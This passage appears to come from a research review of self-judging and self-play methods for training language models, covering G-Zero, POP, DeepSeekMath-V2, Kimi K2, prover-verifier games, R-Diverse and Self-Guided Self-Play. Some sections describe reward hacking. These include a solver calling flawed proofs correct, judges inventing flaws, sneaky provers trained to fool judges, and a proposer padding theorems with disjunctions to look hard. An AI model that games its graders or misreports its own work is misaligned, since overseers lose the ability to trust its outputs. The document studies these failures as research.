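| AIME 2024 | 10.4% | 11.2% | 5.9% | 6.8% |
| AIME 2025 | 7.2% | 12.4% | 0.4% | 0.6% |

The Qwen model got slightly worse on AlpacaEval, the only open-ended benchmark in the evaluation. The largest gain was in competition mathematics, although fewer than 10% of the training pairs were mathematical. Huang and colleagues see this as evidence that structured reasoning transfers from writing and advice to mathematics. Training may instead have brought out abilities the Qwen model already had. The first 100 pairs produced more than 40% of the mathematics gain, the Llama model barely improved, and Qwen models can improve in mathematics even with random rewards. Chu and colleagues measured smaller gains when they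 reran G-Zero.

#### What the guarantee assumes

Huang and colleagues prove that a simplified version of G-Zero approaches the best possible solver. With high probability, at least one round produces a solver for which

```
J(best solver) − J(this solver) ≤ Õ( ε + √η )
```

J is the true quality of the answers minus a penalty for drifting from the reference model, and Õ omits constant and logarithmic factors. Halving the error ε takes about four times as many training pairs. The term η measures the harm from mislabelled pairs, in which the hinted answer is worse, and more data doesn't remove it.

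The proof requires the proposer to cover the questions users ask. If health questions make up 10% of use but only 1% of the training pairs, at least ten times as many pairs are needed as when the shares match. If the proposer never asks about health, the guarantee doesn't apply. The pairs must also expose the current solver's particular weaknesses. Penalising similar questions encourages variety, but it can't ensure this coverage.

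The other main condition is that η is small, so mislabelled pairs must be rare or spread out enough that their effects don't add up. Whether this holds is most of what an outsider would want to know, and the proof assumes it. J-Zero also automatically labelled its decomposed answers as better, though most of them were worse in the first iteration. The proof also assumes that quality is a linear function of fixed features and that training uses standard DPO, while the experiments used a version that corrects for length. It shows that some round is good but gives no way to tell which one.

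### Rubrics as a guard against bias

A rubric still needs a judge, but it limits what the judge can reward. Yu and colleagues' test of misleading answers, mentioned earlier, shows how much this helps. Its 150 pairs of answers were split equally between misleading length, formatting and tone, such as sounding confident or using professional terms. The table gives the share of pairs in which the judge chose the better answer, averaged over nine models.

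| Misleading feature | Without a rubric | With a rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 48% | 75% |
| Formatting | 42% | 70% |
| Tone | 51% | 78% |

The judges did no better than chance on these pairs without a rubric, and all of them improved with one. The best, gpt-oss-120b, went from 50% to 84% accuracy, while two models built specifically to judge answers reached only 65%. Even with a rubric, GPT-4o-mini was right on just 52% of the formatting pairs.

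The pairs were chosen to be misleading, so the results overstate how often judges fail on ordinary answers. They may also understate the problem in training, because no solver had been trained to satisfy these rubrics, and a solver can learn to exploit whatever a rubric leaves out.

In self-play, the model must also write the rubric. If it lacks information about what a good answer contains, its criteria are likely to be vague or wrong. Kimi K2, covered in the next section, relies partly on rubrics written by people. POP instead gives the model a text to use as a reference.

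### POP: taking the rubric from a source text

Huang, Chou and colleagues at Cornell University built POP, which they describe in *Bootstrapping Post-training Signals for Open-ended Tasks* (2026). (The first author, Chengyu Huang, is not the Huang of R-Zero and G-Zero.) POP draws questions from documents, as earlier self-play on unlabelled text did, but it allows long answers. *SCOPE* (2026) points out that the earlier work needed short answers that a program could check.

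One model, Qwen2.5-7B, fills every role:

1. The proposer reads up to 1,024 words of a document and writes a question and a reference answer.
2. The solver writes 32 answers without seeing the document.
3. The model reads the document again, along with the reference answer and a sample of the solver's answers, and writes a rubric of up to five weighted criteria. Where the document contains a correct answer, the rubric quotes it.
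4. The model grades each answer against the rubric, giving 0, 1 or 2 on each criterion, and the final score is the weighted average.
5. DPO trains the solver to prefer the highest-scoring answer to the lowest-scoring one, provided their lengths differ by no more than 100 words.

The model may be no better at judging than at writing, but when it writes the rubric, it has facts that the solver lacks. This lets it judge the solver's work, much as a teacher with the textbook open can mark answers from students who don't have it.

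#### An example from biochemistry

One document describes four bacterial enzymes that break down a modified building block of RNA. The proposer generated a question about which enzymes could do this in people and how to test them. The rubric listed the four enzymes by name, with a weight of 4, and gave a weight of 3 each to the experiment's design and clinical relevance. A 7-billion-parameter model would be unlikely to produce those names without the document.

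The highest-scoring answer named none of the four. It suggested an enzyme from *E. coli* and two others, and it scored 1.0 because it received partial credit on every criterion. The lowest-scoring answer named three unrelated enzymes and received credit only for its experiment, so it scored (4·0 + 3·1 + 3·0)/10 = 0.3.

The ranking was probably right, but the rubric was incomplete because the document also describes an *E. coli* enzyme with the same function. The question was also flawed because it required an answer "given the context of the paper", which the solver had never seen.

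#### How much the source text helped

Huang and colleagues compared the model's rankings of health answers with GPT-4o-mini's. GPT-4o-mini ranked the answer chosen for DPO at least as high as the rejected one in 85.1% of pairs when the model had the document while writing the rubric, and in 82.0% when it didn't. Most of the accuracy therefore came from comparing only the best and worst of many answers. Across all the answers, the correlation between the two rankings was only 0.34 with the document and 0.33 without.

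Access to the document during grading also made little difference to the trained model, which scored 29.6% on health questions with it and about 29% without it. Withholding the document from the proposer as well lowered the score further. The document may therefore be more useful as a source of varied, answerable questions than as an aid to grading.

A stricter test used real health questions with rubrics written by medical experts. POP had no document for these questions. When a language model applied the rubrics, the answer POP preferred was at least as good as the other in 79% of pairs.

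POP ran separately on medical articles, book descriptions and general web pages. The table shows the result of each run on matching benchmarks.

| | Qwen2.5-7B, before | After POP | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, before | After POP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, 500 questions | 26.7 | 29.6 | 40.4 | 41.1 |
| Creative Writing V3 | 42.3 | 44.3 | 59.8 | 62.6 |
| IFEval | 31.8 | 36.7 | 70.3 | 72.3 |
| Arena-Hard, win rate against GPT-4 | 12.3 | 16.2 | 50.1 | 53.8 |

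All eight scores rose, but the standard errors were as large as 1.6 points, so the improvements in creative writing could partly be noise. GPT-4.1-mini graded every benchmark except IFEval, which a program checks. Fine-tuning the base model directly on the reference answers raised its IFEval score slightly more than POP did, to 37.5, but did worse in the other seven comparisons.

Training on health questions did not reduce the base model's performance elsewhere. Its MMLU-Pro score rose from 30% to 45%, but fine-tuning on the reference answers instead raised it to 44%, so the rubrics account for little of this gain. The instruction-tuned model's average on ten other benchmarks barely changed.

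#### Where the text has no answer to offer

For a factual question, POP checks whether an answer agrees with a document. This is a reasonable stand-in for accuracy if the document is reliable, which is partly why the researchers chose each collection of texts by hand. But the same small model judges whether the answer agrees, and its scores tend to be higher than GPT-4o-mini's. Using the same rubrics, it gave a higher score 56% of the time and a lower one 23% of the time.

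A story-writing task has no correct answer in the source document. In one example, the proposer read a description of a biography of Theodore Roosevelt Jr. and asked for a 1,000-word scene in which Roosevelt asks General Omar Bradley for a combat command. The rubric rewarded persuasiveness, respectful dialogue, character development, a feasible plan for Roosevelt's service and a length of exactly 1,000 words. Most of these criteria would apply equally well to a memo about the request.

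The winning story got full marks on all five criteria, including length, although it has only about 720 words. A program could have checked the length, but POP had the model judge it.

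## DeepSeekMath-V2 and Kimi K2, where the self-judge starts from labels

Most of the experiments described so far used small models and tried to avoid human labels. Two Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, have reported using self-judging in much larger models. Both first trained the judge on human assessments, then used it to score work that no person had labelled.

### When a right answer is not enough

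*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons not to train mathematical reasoning on final answers alone. The first is that a wrong method can produce a correct answer. For example, cancelling the sixes in 16/64 gives 1/4, which is correct, so a verifier that compares final answers would reward the mistake. The second is that many problems ask for a proof and have no final answer to compare.

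Lean can check a proof without a judge, but only if the proof is written in a formal language. Models trained on final answers often write invalid proofs, and they also accept invalid proofs with obvious flaws. Shao and colleagues therefore think that ordinary-language proofs lacked a generation–verification gap, meaning that models were no better at checking these proofs than at writing them. Without that gap, a model would learn little from judging its own proofs, so they set out to create it by training the judge first.

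### Training the judge on expert scores

The researchers collected 17,503 problems from Art of Problem Solving, a website for competition mathematics. An earlier DeepSeek model wrote proofs and revised them over several rounds, and mathematical experts scored a random sample of the proofs. They gave 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to a sound proof with small errors or omissions, and 0 to a proof with a fatal error.

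The judge, which the paper calls a verifier, reads a problem and a proof without a reference solution. It lists any flaws and gives a score s′. GRPO trained it with the reward

```
format · (1 − |s′ − s|)
```

where s is the expert's score and "format" is 1 if the output has the required form and 0 if not. The judge began as a version of DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a report on a later model, the V3.2 base model has 671 billion parameters.

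This reward depends on the score but not on the reasons for it, so a judge could correctly give a bad proof 0 while inventing the flaw. To prevent this, experts rated some of the judge's analyses, and the researchers used the ratings to train a second judge, the meta-verifier. It assesses whether the reported flaws exist and justify the score. Multiplying the first judge's reward by the meta-verifier's rating reduced the reward for analyses with invented flaws.

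With this change, the average rating of the judge's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its proof scores stayed as accurate. But the ratings came from the meta-verifier, and the judge had been trained to raise them, so the improvement may be smaller than it looks. Training on both sets of expert scores produced one model that could both score proofs and rate analyses.

### Rewarding an honest self-assessment

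Although the solver started from the judge's parameters, it did not judge its own work well. It learned to write proofs that the judge scored highly, but when it had to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even if the separate judge easily found flaws.

Shao and colleagues made the assessment part of the reward. The solver writes a proof, then an analysis of that proof with its own score s′, and receives

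```
format · [ 0.76·s + 0.24·(1 − |s′ − s|)·m ]
```

s is the judge's score for the proof, and m is the meta-verification rating of the solver's analysis. The table applies the formula to invented cases with correct formatting.

| Proof | Judge's score | Solver's own score | Rating of the analysis | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Small gap, admitted | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.62 |
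| Fatal error, admitted | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.24 |
| Fatal error, denied | 0 | 1 | any | 0.00 |
| Fatal error that the judge misses, denied | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Fatal error that the judge misses, admitted | 1 | 0 | any | 0.76 |

The solver gets a higher reward for reporting a fatal error than for reporting that there is none, and a higher reward still for fixing the error before finishing. But its self-assessment counts as honest only if it agrees with the judge, so a solver that reports an error the judge has missed loses 0.24, as the last two rows show.

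### Repeated checks in place of experts

As the solver improved, its errors became subtler and the judge could miss them in a single reading. The judge needed new training labels, but the harder the proofs became, the longer people took to score them. Shao and colleagues first gave human reviewers several of the judge's analyses of each proof to speed up their work, then automated the whole process:

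1. The judge writes n independent analyses of a proof.
2. For each analysis that reports a flaw, the model makes m meta-verification assessments. The analysis counts as valid if most of them confirm it.
3. If at least k of the analyses with the lowest score are valid, that score becomes the label.
4. If no analysis reports a valid flaw, the label is 1. In any other case, the researchers discard the proof or send it to experts.

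Suppose one analysis has a 20% chance of catching a particular flaw. If the analyses are independent, at least one of eight will catch it 83% of the time, and at least one of 32 almost always will. Repetition also makes false alarms more likely, which is why the process needs the confirmation step. If a judge wrongly reports a flaw in 5% of its readings of a correct proof, it will do so at least once in 34% of cases over eight readings, and in 81% over 32.

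Extra readings of a proof don't help if the judge never recognises the error. The faulty proof gets a label of 1, and the next version of the judge learns to accept it. Zhou's audit showed that a solver can drift towards errors its judge accepts, so the errors a judge misses could matter more as training continues.

The automated labels replaced human ones entirely in the last two training iterations. Shao and colleagues report that the labels agreed well with experts in quality checks, but they don't say how often. The table shows the source of the training signal at each stage.

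| Stage | Source of the signal |
|---|---|
| First judge | Experts' scores for proofs |
| Meta-verifier | Experts' ratings of the judge's analyses |
| Solver | The judge's scores and meta-verification, with no reference proofs |
| Judge, last two iterations | Automated labels from repeated checks |

By the definition used here, only the last two stages are unlabelled training, and both depend on judges that learned from experts.

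*AdvancedMathBench* (2026), from another team, describes a proof judge trained with a similar recipe. The judge was trained from a 35-billion-parameter model with GRPO, using a meta-verifier to reward analyses that agree with experts. It reads each proof eight times and accepts it only if it passes every time. Unlike in DeepSeek's automated labelling, a single false alarm is therefore enough to reject a correct proof. The judge reached an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 82.1 on a held-out set, well above GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting.

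### Competition results and the gain from self-checking

For the hardest problems, DeepSeekMath-V2 searched for a proof by both writing and checking candidates. It started with 64 proofs and wrote 64 analyses of each. In each round, it paired each of the 64 highest-scoring proofs with eight of that proof's analyses and wrote a revised proof for every pair. The search stopped when a proof passed all 64 checks or after 16 rounds. Each round can add 512 proofs, so if every new proof also gets 64 analyses, one problem can require more than half a million analyses.

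Experts graded the best proof for each problem.

| Competition | Problems solved | Share of points |
|---|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) 2025 | 5 of 6 | 83.3% |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6, with partial credit on another | 73.8% |
| Putnam 2024 (North American undergraduates) | 11 of 12, with minor errors on the other | 98.3% |

The first two results are at gold-medal level. On the Putnam, the model scored 118 out of 120, and the best human score was 90. Every fully solved problem had a proof that passed all 64 checks, and on the others the model usually identified real flaws in its own work. This is strong evidence that the self-judge could tell good proofs from bad ones, because the standard came from experts rather than another language model. The evidence covers only 24 problems, though, and the two 2024 competitions took place about a year before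 the paper appeared, so the model may have seen solutions to them in training.

These results also don't separate the effects of self-checking, training, and the large search. A more direct test used 31 problems shortlisted for the 2024 IMO. The solver wrote a proof, assessed it, and revised it until it gave the proof full marks or reached the limit on attempts, which was set as high as eight. Average scores improved substantially as the limit rose. The solver repeated this process 32 times per problem, and the proof it rated highest scored well above the average of the 32.

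However, DeepSeek's own judge scored those proofs, and DeepSeek had trained the solver to satisfy related judges. The experiment shows that self-checking improved the proofs by the judge's standard, but the improvement could be smaller by an expert's standard. The same caution applies to the 91 in-house problems on which DeepSeekMath-V2 beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in every category, because DeepSeek's judge scored those too.

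Human graders scored the proofs on IMO-ProofBench, a set of 60 problems. DeepSeekMath-V2 beat Google DeepMind's IMO gold-medal system on the easier half and came close on the harder half. DeepSeek's experts graded only DeepSeekMath-V2, following the benchmark's guidelines, and took the other systems' scores from an earlier study.

### Kimi K2: from mathematics to writing

In DeepSeekMath-V2, the experts' labels and the later self-judging concern the same kind of task. Moonshot made a bolder assumption with Kimi K2, a model with about a trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active for each token. The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) describes reinforcement learning on tasks with verifiers, such as mathematics and code, and on tasks that depend on taste, such as creative writing. For tasks that depend on taste, the model writes several responses, then acts as critic and ranks them by comparing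 them in pairs.

The critic started from labels, since Moonshot had fine-tuned the model on public and in-house preference data. It also judges responses by rubrics. Its core rubrics are clarity and relevance, natural and engaging conversation, and an objective tone without flattery. Two further rules forbid gaming the critic by opening with praise for the user or by explaining why the response is good. Moonshot's staff wrote additional rubrics for particular kinds of instructions. Some rubrics are mandatory, but the critic can weigh the others against its own preferences.

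During reinforcement learning, Moonshot keeps updating the critic with the model's latest answers to tasks that have verifiers. If the model writes two solutions to an equation and only one is right, the verifier's result can be used to train the critic to prefer that one. There is no such verifier for short stories. The method assumes that training on equations also makes the critic better at judging stories, so that it can keep judging them well as the model's writing changes.

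This is plausible for some parts of judging, such as noticing a contradiction or checking whether a response did what the user asked, which matter in both mathematics and fiction. It is less plausible for originality or humour, which solving an equation doesn't test.

Evidence from other studies is mixed. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) found that training a model only to judge its own answers, with correctness labels from a verifier, also improved those answers. This suggests that judging and solving share skills, but it doesn't show that judging mathematics teaches a model to judge prose. Lu and colleagues found that reasoning training made Qwen models accept more of their own wrong answers, so better solving doesn't always bring better judging, even within a subject.

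Moonshot cites K2's performance on open-ended tasks as evidence. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard 2.0, K2's win rate was 85.0%, compared with 72.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 68.5% for Claude Opus 4. On the benchmark's hard prompts, K2's win rate was 54.5% and Opus's was 59.7%. A language model judges both parts and may favor the same kinds of answers as the critic. Human votes are better evidence. In July 2025, K2 ranked fifth overall and first among open models on the LMSYS Arena leaderboard, based on more than 3,000 blind votes.

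All these results compare whole models that differ in size, data and training, so they don't show how much the critic contributed, let alone how much its updates on mathematics and code did. Researchers could test the assumption directly by measuring how often the critic agrees with readers about stories, with and without those updates.

Moonshot acknowledges that its rubrics may make K2 sound more certain than it should on ambiguous questions, because they penalise hedging and reward a single clear answer. In Yu and colleagues' tests, rubrics made judges harder to mislead with a confident tone, but a rubric that penalises doubt could have the opposite effect. None of the core rubrics covers factual accuracy. Moonshot trained a separate judge to catch factual claims that the supplied context doesn't support.

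### How the practice has changed

Both developers now use language-model judges more widely. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (December 2024) describes using the model's own verdicts, combined by voting, as feedback on open-ended questions. DeepSeek-V3 scored 87.0 on RewardBench, a test of judges, and 89.6 with a majority vote over six verdicts. Voting helped most on reasoning, raising the score from 84.3 to 89.2, and made no difference on ordinary chat.

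*DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek, 2026), released in April, reports that for tasks that are hard to verify, the model being trained also judges responses against rubrics. Reinforcement learning improves its judging and its answers together. This replaces the separate reward models that DeepSeek used to train, which output only a number. DeepSeek uses this method when training specialist models for different subjects, and the final model then learns from those specialists.

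*DeepSeek-V4* states that this approach needs only a "minimal set of diverse human annotations" and produces robust scores. Its account of the method includes no comparison with a separate reward model or measurement of the judge's errors. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, far more than most of the research systems that judge themselves, but there is much less published evidence about how well its judge works.

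Moonshot has extended judging to more kinds of task. The *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes language-model judges for coding, web search and the creation of documents and other artifacts, as well as chat. Where a task has a verifier, the judges' scores supplement the verifier's reward. The judges assess qualities that a rule can't easily capture, such as helpfulness, the right level of detail and visual appeal. Moonshot uses several alternative rubrics to make reward hacking harder. The report's description of these judges doesn't specify whether K2.5 grades its own work, as K2 did.

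### Solutions that people can check

A judge trained on expert scores can make a reward more reliable without making the solver's work easier for people to check. Kirchner and colleagues' 2024 prover–verifier game, introduced earlier, addressed how easily people can check that work. Their experiments also show how the judge's size and the form of the reward affect the outcome.

When Kirchner and colleagues trained a model only for correct answers, its solutions grew longer and began to include several ways of solving each problem. Later the solutions became largely unintelligible, although the answers were still right. In the human tests mentioned earlier, contractors had 45 seconds to judge each solution.

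The game alternates between training a small judge, the "verifier" of its name, and training the provers. The judge learns from correct and incorrect solutions by provers from earlier rounds. If V′ is the judge's score for a solution minus the average for its batch, the most successful reward was

```
+V′   if V′ > 0 and the solution suits the prover's role
−V′   if V′ > 0 and it does not
−1    if V′ ≤ 0
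```

The helpful prover is meant to write correct solutions and the sneaky prover incorrect ones. Any solution that the judge finds less convincing than average loses a point, even if it is correct, so the helpful prover has to be clear as well as right. A reward that put correctness first worked less well. The researchers suspect this was because the two provers developed different styles, which let the judge tell them apart without checking the mathematics.

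The judge worked best when it was much smaller than the prover, with between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the prover's pretraining compute. When it had only a ten-thousandth, training was unstable and the provers were weak. When the two were the same size, the provers were accurate but hard to follow, and the judge didn't become harder to fool. This may be because a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a judge like itself, but Kirchner and colleagues could not rule out poorly chosen training settings.

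Within the range of sizes that worked, larger judges were more robust. The researchers trained new sneaky provers to attack the judge from each round. After the first round, no prover trained for up to 8,000 steps fooled a judge with a hundredth of the prover's compute. A judge a tenth of that size remained vulnerable until the fifth round.

By the end of training, people could check the helpful prover's solutions just as well as the starting model's. The prover was also considerably more accurate than the starting model, despite the legibility tax.

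In another experiment, the provers had no roles and were rewarded only for convincing the judge, much as in self-judging. In each round, the researchers trained the prover until fewer than 20% of its answers were correct, then retrained the judge on labelled samples of the prover's work. The judge generally became harder to exploit, but people did not get significantly better at judging the solutions. This second result is uncertain because the pilot study had design flaws. Still, it suggests that making a judge more robust may not be enough to make a solver's work clearer to people.

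Unlike the successful version of the game, DeepSeekMath-V2 has a judge and solver of the same size and no sneaky prover searching for convincing errors. The solver is told to write comprehensive proofs that are easy to follow, and experts graded some of them. But Shao and colleagues didn't measure how quickly or accurately people could check the proofs, so passing 64 checks by the model is weak evidence that a proof is easy for a human reader.

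## Self-Guided Self-Play, where the model judges its own problems

In self-play, the proposer writes the problems that the solver practises on. If the proposer keeps writing the same few kinds of problem, coverage narrows, even when every answer is rewarded correctly. Several studies have measured this narrowing. Self-Guided Self-Play, a system from Stanford University, is designed to prevent it by having a copy of the model judge the problems instead of the answers.

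### Problems that only look new

R-Zero rewards its proposer for questions that split the solver's votes and penalizes similar wording within a batch. The proposer can still reuse questions from earlier iterations, or change a question's story but keep its mathematics. For example, a puzzle about chickens and rabbits may need the same equations as one about cars and wheels.

In *R-Diverse*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) measured both kinds of repetition. To compare the skills that questions require, they had a code model translate each question into a short Python program that solves it, with neutral names in place of the chickens and rabbits. Another model turned each program into an embedding, a list of numbers that puts similar programs close together. By this measure, R-Zero's questions became more alike, both within and across iterations, while R-Zero's own repetition penalty kept falling.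 GPT-4o also compared new questions with the three earlier ones most similar to each, and the share it labeled as repeats rose from 71% to 84%.

R-Diverse keeps R-Zero's voting but changes the penalty for repetition. The proposer loses reward if a question's program is too close to any earlier program, or to the earlier programs on average. Old questions also make up 30% of the solver's training data, which helps it retain what it has learned. The share of questions with a close predecessor fell only from 59% to 53%.

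The table shows average scores on seven mathematics benchmarks.

| | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42.6% | 49.2% |
| R-Zero, three iterations | 49.1% | 54.7% |
| R-Zero, five iterations | 42.9% | 53.1% |
| R-Diverse, three iterations | 50.7% | 55.4% |
| R-Diverse, five iterations | 52.6% | 56.5% |

By the fifth iteration, R-Zero had lost nearly all of the smaller model's gain. R-Diverse takes its labels from the same kind of vote but kept improving. This suggests that repetition, along with wrong labels, caused much of R-Zero's decline. With the smaller model, removing the comparison with earlier iterations lowered the score by 3.0 points, and going back to comparing wording lowered it by 2.1. The advantage over R-Zero was smaller for the 8-billion-parameter model, whose score on the 2025 AIME problems fell from 16.7% before training to 12.2%. R-Diverse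 also depends on two outside models to measure similarity, and its measure works only for questions that a program can solve.

### Counting kinds of question

The Vendi score expresses the variety of a set of questions as one number, roughly the number of distinct kinds in the set. For n questions, let K be the table of similarities between every pair, with 1 for identical questions and 0 for unrelated ones. If λ_1, …, λ_n are the eigenvalues of K/n, then

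```
Vendi score = exp( −Σ_i λ_i · log λ_i )
```

where an eigenvalue of zero adds nothing to the sum. If a set consists of several groups of identical questions, the non-zero eigenvalues are the groups' shares of the set. A hundred copies of one question score 1, and a hundred unrelated questions score 100. Seventy-five copies of one question and 25 of another score about 1.75, less than 2 because the groups are unequal.

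*Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (Dineen, RRV and colleagues, 2026) tracked this score and several others over five iterations of a system based on R-Zero. Most of the narrowing happened between the first and second iterations. The solver's average agreement with itself on new questions rose from 0.50 to 0.86 with 4-billion-parameter models and from 0.71 to 0.92 with 8-billion-parameter ones. The task filter discards questions above 0.7 as too easy, so it was throwing out most of the proposer's questions. The Vendi score stopped rising just as early.

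Simpler measures did not detect the change. Self-BLEU and the novelty rate both stayed flat throughout. Self-BLEU counts word sequences that questions share, and the novelty rate is the fraction of questions whose embeddings are at least a set distance from those of all questions in earlier iterations.

Dineen and colleagues keep the proposer from settling on fixed phrases by blocking a random part of its vocabulary, with a new selection for every batch. A blocked token has zero probability. With a quarter of the vocabulary blocked, the 8-billion-parameter solver averaged 43.8% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 39.4% without blocking and 38.9% before any training. The smaller model was less able to work without the blocked tokens. Blocking a quarter of the vocabulary lowered its average from 38.3% to 36.5%, while blocking 15% raised it to 39.3%.

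To test the questions separately from their labels, the researchers took the last iteration's questions from the 8-billion-parameter runs and kept those whose answers GPT-5-mini confirmed, between 20% and 31% of each set. They then trained a fresh 4-billion-parameter model on them. It averaged 41.3% after training on the questions written with blocked vocabulary and 38.2% after training on the ordinary ones, so the more varied questions were more useful for training even when the labels in both sets were reliable. Blocking tokens didn't make the labels more accurate, since only 32% to 39% of the proposer's answers were right by the end with or without it.

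### Examples and documents as a source of variety

Yu and colleagues used the Vendi score, a measure of diversity, to test how much outside examples help a proposer vary its queries. They prompted models for 1,000 queries in each condition, without training them. With no examples, DeepSeek-V4 and GPT-5.5 produced the most varied sets, scoring 12.0 and 11.1. When the prompts drew on a whole dataset of human-written instructions, the score rose to 29.1. Showing the model a few instructions as context, or having it rewrite single ones, gave scores closer to the dataset's own 20.0.

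The score of 29.1 doesn't prove that the proposer went beyond its examples, because it was measured on 1,000 queries, while the researchers sampled only 175 instructions from the dataset. A larger set can contain more kinds. Comparing 12.0 with 29.1 is fairer, since both sets are the same size. That comparison shows that even a strong model asked for "anything" produces a fairly narrow range, though a trained proposer might behave differently.

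Liu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *SPICE*, gave the proposer documents. One model plays both roles. As proposer, it reads a passage and writes a question with an answer taken from the text. As solver, it must answer without the passage, and a program compares the two answers. If v is the variance of the solver's results, counting 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, a valid question earns the proposer

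```
reward = exp( −(v − 0.25)² / 0.02 )
```

With eight attempts, SPICE's reward is 1 if four are right, about 0.37 if one is, and 0.04 if none is. Absolute Zero's formula would give 0.875 for one success in eight. SPICE's steeper penalty for very hard questions makes sense because if the solver almost never matches a question's reference answer, that answer may be wrong, either because the document is wrong or because the model misread it.

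In one example, the proposer generated problems from the same passage about the solar system at different stages of training. An early problem was to find the diameter of the Moon, which the passage states. A later one was to find the distance to a star that an alien moon exactly covers during an eclipse, which requires ratios.

SPICE raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average on eleven benchmarks from 35.8% to 44.9%. In the researchers' own runs, R-Zero reached 39.5% and Absolute Zero reached 40.7%. In a separate comparison, SPICE reached 43.9% with documents and 40.7% without them. The choice of documents also mattered, as these results for the same model show.

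| Documents | Mathematics, seven benchmarks | General reasoning, four benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40.3% | 27.9% |
| Mathematics only | 53.4% | 29.8% |
| General only | 44.4% | 37.0% |
| Both | 50.6% | 35.0% |

Each collection of documents mostly improved performance in its own area. Mathematical documents raised scores by 13 points in mathematics but only two in general reasoning, so the people who choose what the proposer reads still influence which areas the training covers. *WIST* reduces this reliance on human choices by searching the open web and using the solver's results to choose where to search next.

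*SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to SPICE, extends the idea from questions to interactive tasks. The proposer reads documents and writes a small environment as a program, such as a game with its own rules and scoring, together with a hint. The proposer's reward is the difference between the solver's score with the hint and without it. This reward measures whether the hint helped, whereas G-Zero measured only whether a hint changed the answer. With a 30-billion-parameter model, SPADE scored an average of 5.3 points higher across eight benchmarks than the best method that trained on a fixed set of environments.

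### Practice problems for unsolved theorems

Self-Guided Self-Play gives the proposer specific problems to work towards. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) began with 3,323 theorems written in Lean, ranging from school to undergraduate mathematics, after using other models to remove theorems that were easy or appeared to be false. The aim was to prove as many of the 3,323 as possible. Lean checks every proof, so the model never judges whether its own proofs are correct.

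The solver, the proposer and the judge of problems, called the guide, all start from DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B. This model had already had extensive reinforcement learning in Lean. Each round has five steps:

1. The solver makes eight attempts at every theorem.
2. For each theorem that it has never proved, the proposer writes an easier, related one.
3. The solver makes eight attempts at each new theorem, and Lean checks them.
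4. The guide scores how relevant each new theorem is to its target and how clearly the proposer has stated it.
5. The solver trains on correct proofs of theorems that it solved in at most half of its attempts, and the proposer trains on the reward below.

The solver and proposer have separate parameters. The guide's parameters stay fixed during self-play. It gives up to 5 points for relevance, a complexity score from 0 to 4 for the conclusion, and a redundancy score of 1 if the theorem has unnecessary premises. The proposer's reward combines these with difficulty:

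```
difficulty = 1 − solve rate
             (0 if no attempt succeeds, or if the theorem
              is among the easiest 30% of the batch)

guide      = max(0, relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy))
             (0 if complexity is 3 or 4)

reward     = difficulty × guide
```

Suppose the solver can't prove that a² + b² + c² + abc ≥ 4 for positive numbers a, b and c that add up to 3. The table gives scores for three invented theorems that the proposer might write for it. None has unnecessary premises or is among the easiest 30%.

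| New theorem | Attempts solved | Difficulty | Relevance | Complexity | Guide | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| For the same a, b and c, a² + b² + c² ≥ 3 | 2 of 8 | 0.75 | 4 | 0 | 7 | 5.25 |
| For the same a, b and c, a² + b² + c² ≥ 3, or abc > 2, or a = 2b, or c² = 7 | 1 of 8 | 0.875 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| For every whole number n, n⁵ − n is divisible by 30 | 1 of 8 | 0.875 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 3.50 |

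Scored on difficulty alone, the second and third theorems would rank above the first. The guide reverses this, but the theorem about divisibility still scores two-thirds as high as the useful one, despite being unrelated to the target. This is because the formula adds relevance and clarity together, so a clear theorem gets partial credit even if it is irrelevant.

### What the guide added

Bailey and colleagues ran training for much longer than most self-play studies, with more than 230 passes through the theorems. They fitted a curve to the share of theorems solved at least once to estimate where progress would level off. The estimated limit was 7% higher than that of the best of three reinforcement-learning methods that trained only on the original theorems.

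After about 200 rounds, the 7-billion-parameter model also overtook the pass@4 of a 671-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2. By then the smaller model had made about 1,600 attempts at every theorem and trained on its successes, while the larger one had made only four attempts, with no training. The result shows what a small model can do with a lot of compute on a fixed set of problems, but not that it is a better prover.

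Another comparison used the 1,346 theorems that the best reinforcement-learning run never solved. Self-Guided Self-Play solved almost 10% of them, but it used 8 million generated outputs, while the reinforcement-learning run used 4 million. This choice of theorems also favours any other run, since a repeat of the same reinforcement-learning method would probably solve a few by luck.

In an ablation where the proposer no longer saw the unsolved target theorems and trained on difficulty alone, self-play did no better than ordinary reinforcement learning. The proposer wrote plenty of hard theorems, but they didn't help with the targets. When it saw the targets but the guide wasn't used, the projected limit was 65.5%, and adding the guide raised this to 67.1%. Most of the improvement therefore came from writing problems for particular theorems. The guide added 1.6 points, which is not much more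 than the fit's uncertainty of 1.1, although the version with the guide was also ahead at every stage of training.

The guide had a much larger effect on the problems. Without it, the proposer eventually wrote long conclusions that joined many statements with "or". These disjunctions appeared in more than 80% of its theorems, compared with fewer than 10% of the originals, and conclusions grew to nearly ten times the original length. The solver proved more of these theorems than of those written with a guide, but fewer of the targets. A disjunction is true if any one of its parts is true, so adding parts may be an easy way to make a theorem look hard while keeping it provable.

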